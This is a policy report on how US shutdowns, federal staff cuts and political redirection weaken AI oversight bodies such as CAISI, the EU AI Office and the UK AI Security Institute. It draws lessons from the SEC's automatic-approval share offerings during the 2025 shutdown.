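# AI oversight when regulators lose capacity through shutdowns and staffing cuts

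## How regulators lose capacity

AI oversight means checking that AI systems do not cause serious harm and stepping in when they do. Governments rely on two main tools. In a pre-deployment review, a government or independent body tests or examines an AI model before the developer releases it. In an incident report, a developer or user tells an authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Both tools depend on people to run the tests, interpret the results, and read and act on the reports.

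A regulator can lose the staff it depends on. In the United States, it may have to close for days or weeks because Congress has not approved its funding in time. In any country, it may shrink through layoffs, resignations and unfilled posts. AI oversight is too new to have much of a record of either, but the agencies that regulate securities, medicines and aviation have one, much of it from the 43-day US government shutdown of October and November 2025.

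### Why a late budget closes an agency

Twelve annual spending bills fund most federal agencies, and Congress is supposed to pass them before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. When the bills are late, Congress can pass a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, which generally extends the previous year's funding for some weeks or months. If an agency has neither, it enters a funding lapse, better known as a shutdown. Congress has finished all the bills on time for only four fiscal years since 1977, according to *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's own research staff.

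When an agency's funding lapses, the Antideficiency Act, a group of statutes whose oldest part dates from 1870, requires it to furlough its staff, that is, order them to take temporary unpaid leave. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Government Shutdowns* (2026) that two provisions together have this effect. The first forbids officials to commit the government to a payment before Congress has appropriated the money. An employee who works with a supervisor's permission earns a salary that the government then owes, so a supervisor who lets staff keep working breaks the law. The second forbids agencies to accept voluntary services, so staff cannot work for nothing instead. Officials who violate the Act risk suspension or dismissal, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison, though the Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone.

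For more than a century, officials read the Act more loosely. Agencies without money cut back on hiring and travel, kept their staff working, and waited for Congress to approve the spending afterwards. Two legal opinions changed this in 1980, one by the Attorney General and one by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Comptroller General concluded that the law required agencies without funding to close, although he did not think Congress wanted them to.

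A duty in an agency's statute, even a mandatory one, does not allow the agency to stay open during a funding lapse, according to a longer legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service. Congress very rarely gives agencies express permission to spend money before it is appropriated. If Congress ordered an office to review every new AI model within thirty days but gave it only ordinary annual funding, the order would not keep any reviewers at work during a lapse.

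### Who keeps working

Some staff keep working during a funding lapse. Exempt staff are paid from money that has not lapsed, such as industry fees or carried-over multi-year funds. Excepted staff depend on money that has lapsed, so they work unpaid until the lapse ends. They stay on because their work protects life or property or because the law otherwise allows or requires it.

The life-or-property test is narrower than it sounds. Executive agencies ask whether the work is reasonably connected to the safety of people or property, and then whether delay would make significant harm reasonably likely. In 1990 Congress added that the exception does not cover "ongoing, regular functions of government" whose suspension would pose no imminent threat. GAO reads "property" to mean only what the government owns or is responsible for. But each agency applies the test to itself, and any ruling against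 it comes late, if at all. GAO found in 2021 that the IRS had broken the Antideficiency Act by processing tax payments during an earlier shutdown, and the IRS did so again in 2025.

In a shutdown, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, would keep about 405 of its roughly 3,988 employees as excepted staff and about 180 as exempt staff on carried-over funds, according to its *Operations Plan Under A Lapse In Appropriations And Government Shutdown* (2026), dated 27 January. The other 3,400 or so would have about four hours on the first morning to lock up files, cancel meetings and set an out-of-office message. After that, they could not volunteer or do official work on their government laptops. An earlier version of the plan would have kept only about 9% of the staff, Prentice and Gillison (2025) reported for Reuters on the eve of the October lapse.

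The remaining 585 people seek emergency court orders against fraud, watch the markets and money market funds for signs of distress, and read incoming tips. They do not review companies' filings, approve new investment advisers, carry out routine examinations or, unless property is at risk, open investigations. A contractor keeps the electronic filing system running, so documents continue to arrive even though almost nobody at the agency may process them. The SEC assigns its carried-over money to exempt staff for "priority" work, which includes writing rules and public communications, rather than for inspections. Agency leaders decide how to use funds that survive a lapse, and they need not spend them on safety checks.

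In its January 2026 plan, the Department of Transportation (2026) expected to furlough 10,552 of the 44,625 employees of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), fewer than a quarter, compared with about 85% at the SEC. The danger is immediate if air traffic controllers stop work, but it builds up over months if examiners stop visiting investment firms. The exception therefore suits people who respond to emergencies much better than people whose routine checks prevent them, and much AI oversight is preventive. Agency lawyers would have to decide, probably under time pressure, whether testing a new model counts as protecting life.

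### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service counts 23 funding lapses since fiscal year 1977, about half of which lasted three days or less. Fiscal year 2026 had three lapses totaling 120 days, while no earlier year had more than 34 days.

| Dates | Full days without funds | Who lost funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | 42 | All agencies that rely on annual spending bills; Congress had passed none of the twelve |
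| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | 3 | Agencies under six of the bills, including Defense, Health and Human Services, Transportation, State, Homeland Security and the SEC |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | 75 | Homeland Security only |

Journalists usually count the first lapse as 43 days because they include 12 November, the day the funding law took effect. That lapse was the longest full shutdown in US history. The second had little effect because two of its three days fell on a weekend.

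Whether an agency closes depends on which bill funds it, and that is not always the bill that funds the rest of its department. The Food and Drug Administration belongs to the health department but gets its annual funding from the agriculture bill, which Congress passed for the full year in November 2025. The January 2026 lapse therefore did not affect it. The lapse also did not affect the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, because Congress had passed that department's bill a week earlier. The effect was uneven even within Homeland Security, where two immigration and border agencies could draw on money from a separate 2025 law.

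The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not finished the twelve appropriations bills by 30 November, and that senators expected another stopgap, which would move the deadline to February or March. Some Democrats wanted to attach limits on spending for the war with Iran, and it was unclear whether Congress would avoid a lapse.

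### Staff cuts have no reopening day

When a shutdown ends, staff return, usually on the next working day, and a 2019 law entitles them to their missed pay, though in October 2025 President Trump threatened to withhold it from furloughed workers. The agency has a backlog but the same staff to clear it.

Agencies also lose staff permanently, and many people left in 2025. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that civilian staff at 22 major agencies fell 11.3%, from 2,268,585 in December 2024 to 2,012,614 in January 2026, as nearly 378,000 people left and about 127,000 joined. All 22 agencies shrank. Homeland Security lost about 1% of its staff, Transportation 8%, Commerce 15%, Health and Human Services 20% and Education 46%. The decline has not reversed since. In September 2026, the federal personnel office's running count, OPM's *Workforce Changes*, showed 258,108 fewer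 employees than on 20 January 2025, though it was missing some defence department figures and does not cover quite the same agencies as GAO's count.

Formal layoffs account for under 2% of these departures. GAO found that 83% of those who left had retired or resigned, about 129,000 of them through a scheme that gave employees months of paid leave if they agreed to go. Managers choose which posts to cut in a layoff, but they don't choose who resigns or retires, and retirements take the longest-serving staff. A hiring freeze then keeps the vacant posts empty. GAO recorded that the 2025 freeze, which had exceptions for public safety and national security among other things, had become indefinite by June 2026. The Social Security Administration lost 8,146 people in the year and hired 91. Lifting a freeze does not bring back the knowledge of those who left. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical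 agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) quotes experts who expected that replacing the agencies' lost expertise would take a long time.

An agency that sends home 85% of its staff during a 43-day shutdown loses roughly as much working time as one that goes eight months with 15% fewer staff. The shutdown makes headlines, but the agency with fewer staff is still short of people after the eight months.

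Capacity lost to staff cuts is also much harder to see than capacity lost to a shutdown. Before a shutdown, an agency has to decide which functions will continue, and it publishes the plan; the SEC's includes an emergency telephone number for each division. Staff cuts require no such plan, so an office can lose everyone who read a certain kind of report without anyone having to announce it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* that the administration disclosed so little about where the cuts fell that outsiders could not judge their effect on agencies' work during 2025.

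A shutdown can also lead to staffing cuts. During the 2025 shutdown the White House budget office urged agencies to consider dismissing furloughed staff whose programmes had no other funding and did not match the president's priorities. According to Milliken (2025) in *Policy primer*, the office argued that once the money lapsed the law no longer required the programmes. Unions sued, arguing that a lapse in funding does not repeal any law. On 10 October the budget office announced that layoffs had begun, and the Commerce Department was reportedly among the agencies affected. A federal court halted the layoffs five days later. Congress then annulled the notices in the law that ended the shutdown and barred new ones until 30 January 2026.

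### What happens when nobody answers

When a company needs a regulator's answer, or must give the regulator time to object, the law needs a default rule for what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. Default rules take three main forms.

Under **automatic approval**, an authority's failure to object by a deadline counts as permission. For example, if an authority has thirty days to object to the release of an AI model and does not, the developer may release it.

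Under **required approval**, nothing may go ahead until the regulator decides. The SEC applies this rule to new investment advisers, so their applications wait during a funding lapse.

Tolling suspends a deadline while the regulator is closed. For example, when a stock exchange proposes a change to its own rules, days on which a funding lapse closes the SEC do not count as business days. A proposal that arrives during the lapse is treated as filed on the next business day after the SEC reopens.

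Pausing the approval deadline while a regulator is formally closed may prevent automatic approvals during a shutdown. It does not help when an agency has lost a third of its reviewers but remains open, because the deadline keeps running and applications are still approved if the agency does not respond in time. A pause is also little use when the risky activity is already under way, since it only gives the regulator longer to respond while the risk continues.

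A system **fails safe** if it moves to the less risky state when its overseer is absent. Engineers design railway signals, for example, to show red when the power fails. For a regulated activity, the less risky state may be stopping, slowing down, or having someone else do the check. Requiring approval is therefore not always safe when the regulator is absent, because it holds back medicines that patients need and software fixes for known faults as well as dangerous products.

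Default rules also apply only where someone has to ask or give notice first. They don't cover what happens to an incident report that nobody opens. During a shutdown, the SEC keeps staff on its tip line to look for emergencies, but ordinary investor complaints go unanswered until the government reopens. An AI oversight body therefore needs to settle, for each of its duties and before the staff are gone, what happens to the risky activity when nobody answers and who finds out if it goes wrong.

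## Listing the AI oversight duties that depend on a few staff

To settle those questions in advance, a designer needs an inventory that lists, for each body that oversees AI, its legal basis, funding, staff, main duty, and what stops if the staff are absent. The table covers the main bodies that oversee frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

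| Body | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Main duty | What stops without staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Created by the department in 2023; no statute of its own | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Small team, acting director | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | Most federal testing before release |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | EU AI Act; 2024 Commission decision | Within the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | Enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models | Demands for documents, model evaluations, fines |
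| National authorities in EU countries | EU AI Act; national laws | National budgets | Varies widely | Check AI systems on the market | Inspections, follow-up of serious incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the science department; no regulatory powers | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Tests models before and after release; research | Test results for ministers and developers |
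| California Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | Within the two agencies' budgets | Shared with other work | The office receives incident reports; the Attorney General sues violators | Reading of reports, penalties |
| New York office in the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Charges on large developers | New office | Collects disclosures and incident reports | Reading of both, annual public report |

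Developers do not need permission from any of these bodies to release a model. If the bodies lost all their staff, new models would come out on the same dates, but governments would know less about them. The effect is close to automatic approval, except that there is no period in which an objection would count.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers in the table. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the office is short of staff, a panel of independent scientists may still notice a dangerous model and alert it, but only the Commission can act on the alert. A late budget would not close the office, because the EU treaties would let the Commission spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. The office and the national authorities are more vulnerable to a shortage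 of qualified staff. The AI Act requires governments to give the national authorities enough money and expert staff, and to report every two years on whether they have. That reporting duty is close to a legal requirement to keep an inventory, but many governments missed the first deadline, in August 2025, which was only to name their authorities.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best resourced of the testing bodies. It says that it has "long-term resourcing commitments" on top of its annual £66 million, and that companies give it access to their models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much quicker at a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute cannot order a company to act on such a finding.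 If its testers left, no legal process would stall, but the government might not learn that the attack had become easier.

California and New York rely on written disclosures from developers, and neither state has a laboratory that tests frontier models. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to an emergency office that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. New York gives similar work to a financial regulator, which can charge the developers for it and so depends less on the state's annual budget.

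### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory. Because no statute created it, a later administration could rename it or change its work without Congress's approval.

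The first threat came in February 2025, when the new administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST (Frazier 2025, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*), out of a workforce of about 3,400 (Fortune 2025). Federal employees are typically on probation for their first year. Fortune's judgment that the institute was "effectively done for" was premature. Sources told Axios the same month that technical staff might be spared, that the institute was still working on the national security risks of frontier models, and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. Some Republican senators also resisted gutting the agency. But dismissing the most recent hires hurts the newest offices most, and almost every AI oversight body is new.

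In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary testing agreements but steered evaluations towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave the centre the job of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan then gave the centre seventeen more tasks.

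CAISI's funding did not keep pace with its tasks. The congressional agreement on fiscal 2026 spending, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI's tasks would cost as much as $84 million. It put the cost of monitoring the field and running evaluations alone at $13.7 million, more than CAISI's whole budget.

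Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for the next fiscal year, though that would also have to fund a new grant programme on the security and location of AI chips, and the committee would cut NIST as a whole by about 30%. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed.

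In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in the first Trump administration. Accounts of the reason differ. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being processed as a new hire. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised Burns once worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. If the Post is right, this is a bad sign for recruitment. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them, so ruling out one company's former staff leaves even fewer candidates.

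Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it had always meant the appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it had not named one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running CAISI as well as the rest of the institute.

CAISI's testers kept working through all this. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a small team with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, still testing frontier models as it did under Biden.

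The public, however, saw less of the results. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. The order invited companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. CAISI was expected to go on evaluating models internally. According to a letter about the centre published by the Office of Senator Budd, the order also gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The centre's page at NIST nevertheless lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

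By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) examines in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),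 put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's.

### Independence or influence

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press they feared political interference in decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. Others think working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

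CAISI had little influence from its place in the Commerce Department, which gives the argument for prominence some support. It apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government's intervention in June 2026 took that model offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. In July the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, its scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, NDTV reported. When Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its contact was the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Commerce Department had named CAISI as industry's main point of contact, so an inventory based only on organisation charts would have listed the wrong office for Amazon's warning.

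The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets CAISI's budget, and in August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. If CAISI shows them less of its work, it may find it harder to persuade them to fund more. The proposed chain of command is also awkward because, according to the Journal, Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. The move may well bring CAISI's findings to more senior readers inside the government, but with publication paused, outsiders couldn't tell whether someone had softened a finding before it reached those readers.

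The industry's position also doesn't fully match the critics' fear, since OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June. But this support is little evidence about whether companies would welcome publication, because a company can want a capable government tester and still prefer to keep its own results private.

### Three causes that look alike

In the autumn of 2026 CAISI's testers were still at work, and the main change was who received their results. From outside, the office seemed to have run out of staff because it had no permanent director, published little and was left out of new initiatives. A regulator can go quiet because its funding has lapsed, its staff have left, or its political superiors have redirected or silenced it, and each cause needs a different remedy.

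A funding lapse can bring layoffs, as in October 2025, but an office can also lose its experts while its funding continues. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security. They coordinated the agencies that handle biohazards and advised senior officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that cuts early in Trump's second term depleted that expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences against biological attacks, as officials increasingly feared that AI could help people make deadly pathogens.

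Funding that does not lapse protects an office against a shutdown, but not against a hiring freeze or an order not to publish. Tolling does not help in those two cases either, because the office is still formally open.

Higher pay, quicker hiring and limits on dismissing probationary employees would help an AI testing office keep its experts, but those experts would still have to go home when funding lapsed. The fiscal 2026 spending agreement requires agencies in CAISI's spending bill to give 45 days' notice of formal layoffs and personnel actions, according to Federal Budget IQ. Such a rule gives Congress time to object to a layoff, but it does little about resignations.

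An office that is kept from reporting its findings needs different remedies. Congress could require CAISI to publish its evaluations within a set time, except for dangerous technical details. It could also give the director a fixed term, or require testers to send every evaluation to a congressional committee as soon as they finish it. These measures would make it harder to suppress findings, but they would not help an office that has no staff left to run the tests.

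An inventory should say whether each duty is most exposed to a funding lapse, a shortage of qualified staff, or political pressure. CAISI is exposed to all three because it depends on annual appropriations and a handful of hard-to-replace specialists, and the administration can rewrite its instructions. For the EU AI Office, the main danger is a shortage of qualified staff, but political pressure is also possible because the Commission that runs it also conducts trade negotiations with the United States. The New York office should be better protected against a late state budget than against the difficulty of hiring people who understand frontier models.

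Writing CAISI into law would help with part of this by making the centre harder to abolish and giving Congress more control over its duties. How far it would protect the centre's independence depends on details that the committee postponed or that politics may change. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have lifted a cap on the number of critical technical experts the centre could hire.

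### Whether states can stand in

If the federal tester stops work, the states are the obvious substitutes within the United States. Frazier argued in February 2025 that the planned cuts at NIST might push states to fill the gap, because legislators would conclude that the federal government could not enforce AI rules. California and New York passed frontier AI laws later that year, though they had other reasons to act and had debated such laws before the cuts.

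State laws can serve as a back-up only while federal law does not override them. Congress can preempt state law, and there have been several attempts to do this for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers too onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost grants can make a state reluctant to enforce one.

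The proposal most relevant to oversight capacity is a bipartisan one led by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. As Roll Call described it in June 2026, when it was still a draft, it would put CAISI into law, set rules on the safety of frontier models and preempt many state AI laws. Companies would benefit from having one set of rules instead of several, and safety might benefit too if the federal rules are good. But if the preempted laws included those of California and New York, the next funding lapse could close the federal office when no state had authority to step in. Congress could reduce that risk by suspending preemption whenever the federal body is closed or falls below a stated number of technical staff, although companies would then have to keep track of both federal and state rules.

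Even with their laws intact, the states can replace only part of what CAISI does. They can collect incident reports and sue companies that break their own published safety plans, but they cannot yet run CAISI's tests, and developers have no duty to let them. California's law allows its emergency office to accept compliance with a comparable federal reporting rule in place of its own. This spares companies from filing twice, but if the federal office loses the staff who read those reports, California also loses its information about the incidents. The UK institute comes closer than any state to matching CAISI's testing. It already examines American models before release, but it answers to British ministers and has no obligation to tell the American public what it finds.

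## Approval by silence: share offerings in the 2025 shutdown

Unlike an AI developer releasing a new model, a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to wait for the SEC, which has a legal deadline for objecting. During the shutdown of October and November 2025, many of these deadlines passed while the SEC's reviewers were on furlough, and companies sold their shares without a final answer. Little seems to have gone wrong, probably largely because of safeguards that AI oversight lacks.

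### How an offering takes effect without an answer

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before the sale, the company files a registration statement with the SEC that describes its business, accounts and risks. Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

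Under Section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, a registration statement takes effect twenty days after the company files it, unless the SEC picks an earlier date. The company may then sell the shares. If it amends the statement before the twenty days are up, the count normally starts again. The SEC can refuse a statement that appears incomplete or inaccurate, but it must notify the company within ten days of the filing. It can also issue a stop order at any time to suspend a statement that contains an untrue claim or omits an important fact.

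Congress therefore chose automatic approval, but companies normally opt out by adding a delaying amendment, a paragraph allowed by the SEC's Rule 473 that in practice makes approval required. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2025) that this postpones the effective date until the SEC sets one or the company files a further amendment to restore the automatic count. Staff read the statement and send comment letters with questions, and the company answers and revises. Once staff are satisfied, they declare the statement effective on a date that suits the company.

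Companies have good reasons to give up the automatic route. Twenty days leaves little time for several rounds of questions, and each revised draft would restart the count. A company that ignored the staff's comments would also risk a stop order soon after its shares began trading.

During a funding lapse, a registration statement that keeps the delaying amendment cannot take effect, because nobody is there to declare it effective. The company can instead file an amendment that replaces the delaying language with the wording in Rule 473(b), which states that the registration will take effect automatically. Freshfields' *Government Shutdown & the SEC Practical Advice for Public Companies* (2025) warned clients on the first day of the 2025 lapse that removing the old wording alone does not start the waiting period.

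Unlike the deadline for stock exchanges' rule changes, the 20-day wait before a registration statement takes effect kept running during the closure, including weekends and holidays. Under the SEC's counting rule, each day begins at 5:30 p.m., so the twentieth day begins 19 days after filing. *Government Shutdown Blues* (Lynn, 2025) gives the example of a statement filed before 5:30 p.m. on 10 October, which would take effect at 5:30 p.m. on 29 October. The SEC's ten days for sending a refusal notice ran out sooner.

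Some large companies did not need the workaround. Those that qualify as "well-known seasoned issuers" can file a general registration at any time, and it takes effect without review. US securities law therefore already sets different default rules depending on a company's track record, giving established companies immediate approval while newcomers choose between a 20-day wait and a full review.

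### The price rule that blocked the route

Until 9 October, a company using the automatic route for an IPO had to name an exact price at the start and keep it for 20 days, because changing the price required an amendment that restarted the count. Companies normally announce a price range, present themselves to investors for a week or two, and set the final price just before trading starts. The SEC's Rule 430A lets them leave the price out of the registration statement until then, but only if the SEC has "declared effective" the statement. The rule therefore did not apply to statements that took effect through the passage of time.

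On 9 October the division's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left the price out, whether their statements took effect during the shutdown or after it. The rule itself did not change, but companies could now start with a range and settle the price at the end. *Corp Fin's Updated Shutdown Guidance* (Ervine, 2025), a blog post for securities lawyers, says the change makes Section 8(a) "a much more workable option". Some companies responded by filing deliberately wide price ranges, according to IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* (2025), so investors had less information than usual.

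The industry asked for the change. Cooley, the law firm that advised the travel software company Navan, says that it, Navan and other law firms told the SEC in early October about problems with the shutdown rules. The division could not review a prospectus that week, but could make it easier to sell shares without a review. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, later celebrated the first results by posting that "the IPO market is still open for business". Officials who stay at work in a closure can loosen a default rule by announcing what they will not enforce. An AI law with a statutory default would need to specify whether they may do that.

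Three lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb counted the companies that took the route (Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee, 2025, *Taking the Plunge*). They found the automatic wording in 132 of the standard registration forms filed from 1 October to 6 November.

| Type of filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Resale of shares already issued to private investors | 51 |
| Traditional IPOs | 30 |
| IPOs of SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a business later | 20 |
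| Further share sales by public companies | 10 |
| Direct listings | 2 |
| Equity lines and other unusual deals | 19 |

About 73% of these filings were amendments to earlier filings, which suggests that many of the companies had already answered the staff's first comments. The IPOs were mostly small. The vast majority of filings in the period kept the delaying amendment, so most companies preferred to wait.

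In the 2018–19 shutdown, the lawyers found only 23 filings with the automatic wording and knew of none that took effect. That shutdown lasted about five weeks, long enough for a 20-day count to finish, so the greater length of the 2025 shutdown cannot fully explain the difference. The relaxed price rule and encouragement from the SEC's leadership probably also mattered.

### Who went first

MapLight Therapeutics, a biotechnology company with a schizophrenia drug in trials, filed on 6 October, before the guidance changed, so it had to set a fixed price of $17 a share. Its registration statement took effect on 25 October (Cooley, *MapLight Therapeutics Announces $258.9 Million IPO and Concurrent Private Placement*, 2025), and trading began on 27 October. The shares closed 8% higher that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech MapLight Jumps 8% in First US IPO Using Shutdown Fix* (2025).

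MapLight was the first operating company to list this way. Reuters described it as the first company to do so, but two SPACs seem to have priced their offerings earlier, as Ervine noted in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025). Exchange-traded funds that hold the cryptocurrencies Solana, Litecoin and Hedera's HBAR followed on 28 October, one from the fund manager Bitwise and two from Canary Capital. Until September, exchanges had needed the SEC to approve a separate rule change before they could list each such fund. The SEC then approved general standards that removed this step. Without those standards, the automatic route would have cleared the funds' registration statements but not their listings.

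Navan's offering came two days after the funds'. According to Dunshee's *Another First* (2025), Navan was the first company to use the revised guidance to offer shares within a price range. No one has pointed to an earlier shutdown in which an IPO went through this way. Romanek guesses in *Historic IPO(s) Price During Government Shutdown* that the last comparable case was in the 1930s, when the SEC's commissioners read the filings themselves and the delaying amendment did not exist.

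### What Navan's fall does and does not prove

Navan amended its filing on 10 October, the day after the guidance changed, to offer its shares at $24 to $26 each. It priced them at $25 and raised $923 million, and trading began on 30 October. Goswami (2025) reported in *The CEO who flouted the shutdown to go public* that companies using the route could not change their price in response to demand, but the 9 October guidance had removed that restriction.

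Navan's shares opened 12% below the offer price and ended the day down 20%. Buyers in the market would pay less than investors had paid in the offering, which does not show that the company hid anything or that the missing SEC sign-off was to blame. SEC staff would not have set or checked the price even if they had been at work. CTech, an Israeli business news site, saw signs of limited enthusiasm while Navan was still presenting to investors. Reuters' *Navan slips in Nasdaq debut as US government shutdown tests IPO market* (2025) described choppy markets. MapLight used the same route three days earlier, and its shares rose.

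The SEC had also completed most of its review of Navan's filing. The company submitted a draft in June 2025, more than three months before the shutdown, and Cooley worked with the SEC's reviewers in the last days of September to clear the remaining comments. Navan skipped the end of the process, when staff check the last changes and give their consent. Its offering is therefore a poor test of what happens when nobody reviews a filing at all.

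An investor did sue over disclosure in February 2026, on behalf of everyone who bought shares in the IPO. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Navan should have revealed a 39% increase in sales and marketing costs in the quarter that ended on 31 October. Navan reported the increase on 15 December, and the shares fell almost 12% the next day to $12.90. They had already lost about 40% of their offer price before that news, so most of the decline came earlier.

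The lawyers who wrote the complaint never mention automatic approval and wrongly state that the SEC declared Navan's filing effective. SEC staff might have asked about recent costs if they had been at work in October, but nobody can know that, and the quarter had not ended when Navan filed. Kahn Swick & Foti, a law firm that represents investors, describes the case as ongoing.

More than a year after the shutdown, nobody appears to have published a comparison between the offerings that took effect automatically and similar ones that staff had cleared. There also seems to be no public record of a court finding or stop order against any of the companies. That absence is only weak evidence that the missing reviews did no harm, because the IPOs were few and mostly small, many of the companies had already been through some review, and misstatements can take years to come to light. Investors can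 generally sue for up to three years after an offering, which for Navan means until late October 2028. Staff comments made after the offerings might reveal problems, but in April 2026 Jenkins (2026) wrote that the SEC was still publishing its comment letters late.

### After the SEC reopened

Staff returned on 13 November to more than 900 registration statements that companies had filed during the closure. *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025) reproduces the nine questions and answers that the division published that day. Under this guidance, staff would finish the reviews they had started before the shutdown and handle the new filings in the order they had arrived. *SEC publishes filing guidance following end of government shutdown* (DLA Piper, 2025) explains that staff first decide whether a filing needs a full review, a targeted review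 or none.

After the 2025 shutdown, companies that had removed the delaying amendment did not have to restore it, although staff had warned in October that they might ask for this. After the 2018–19 shutdown, most companies that had removed it put it back. In 2025 the 20-day counts continued, so a company that filed on 12 November, the last day of the closure, could go ahead with its offering on 1 December, more than two weeks after reviewers returned to work.

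The decision saved staff time and was fair to companies that had relied on the guidance. But companies that skipped the end of the review reached the market well ahead of those that waited. More than a dozen companies had to revise their plans, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025), and a lawyer at Davis Polk expected most pending IPOs to be delayed until 2026. With no visible penalty for going ahead, more companies may choose the automatic route in the next long shutdown. Stopping the 20-day clock during the closure would have removed the advantage of going ahead, but it would also have shut most new companies out of the market for six weeks.

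The same report describes an email telling staff to put registration statements first and routine reviews of public companies' financial statements last. Companies that were already public would therefore get less scrutiny because of the queue of offerings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires the SEC to review each public company's reports at least once every three years.

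### What overload does to reviews

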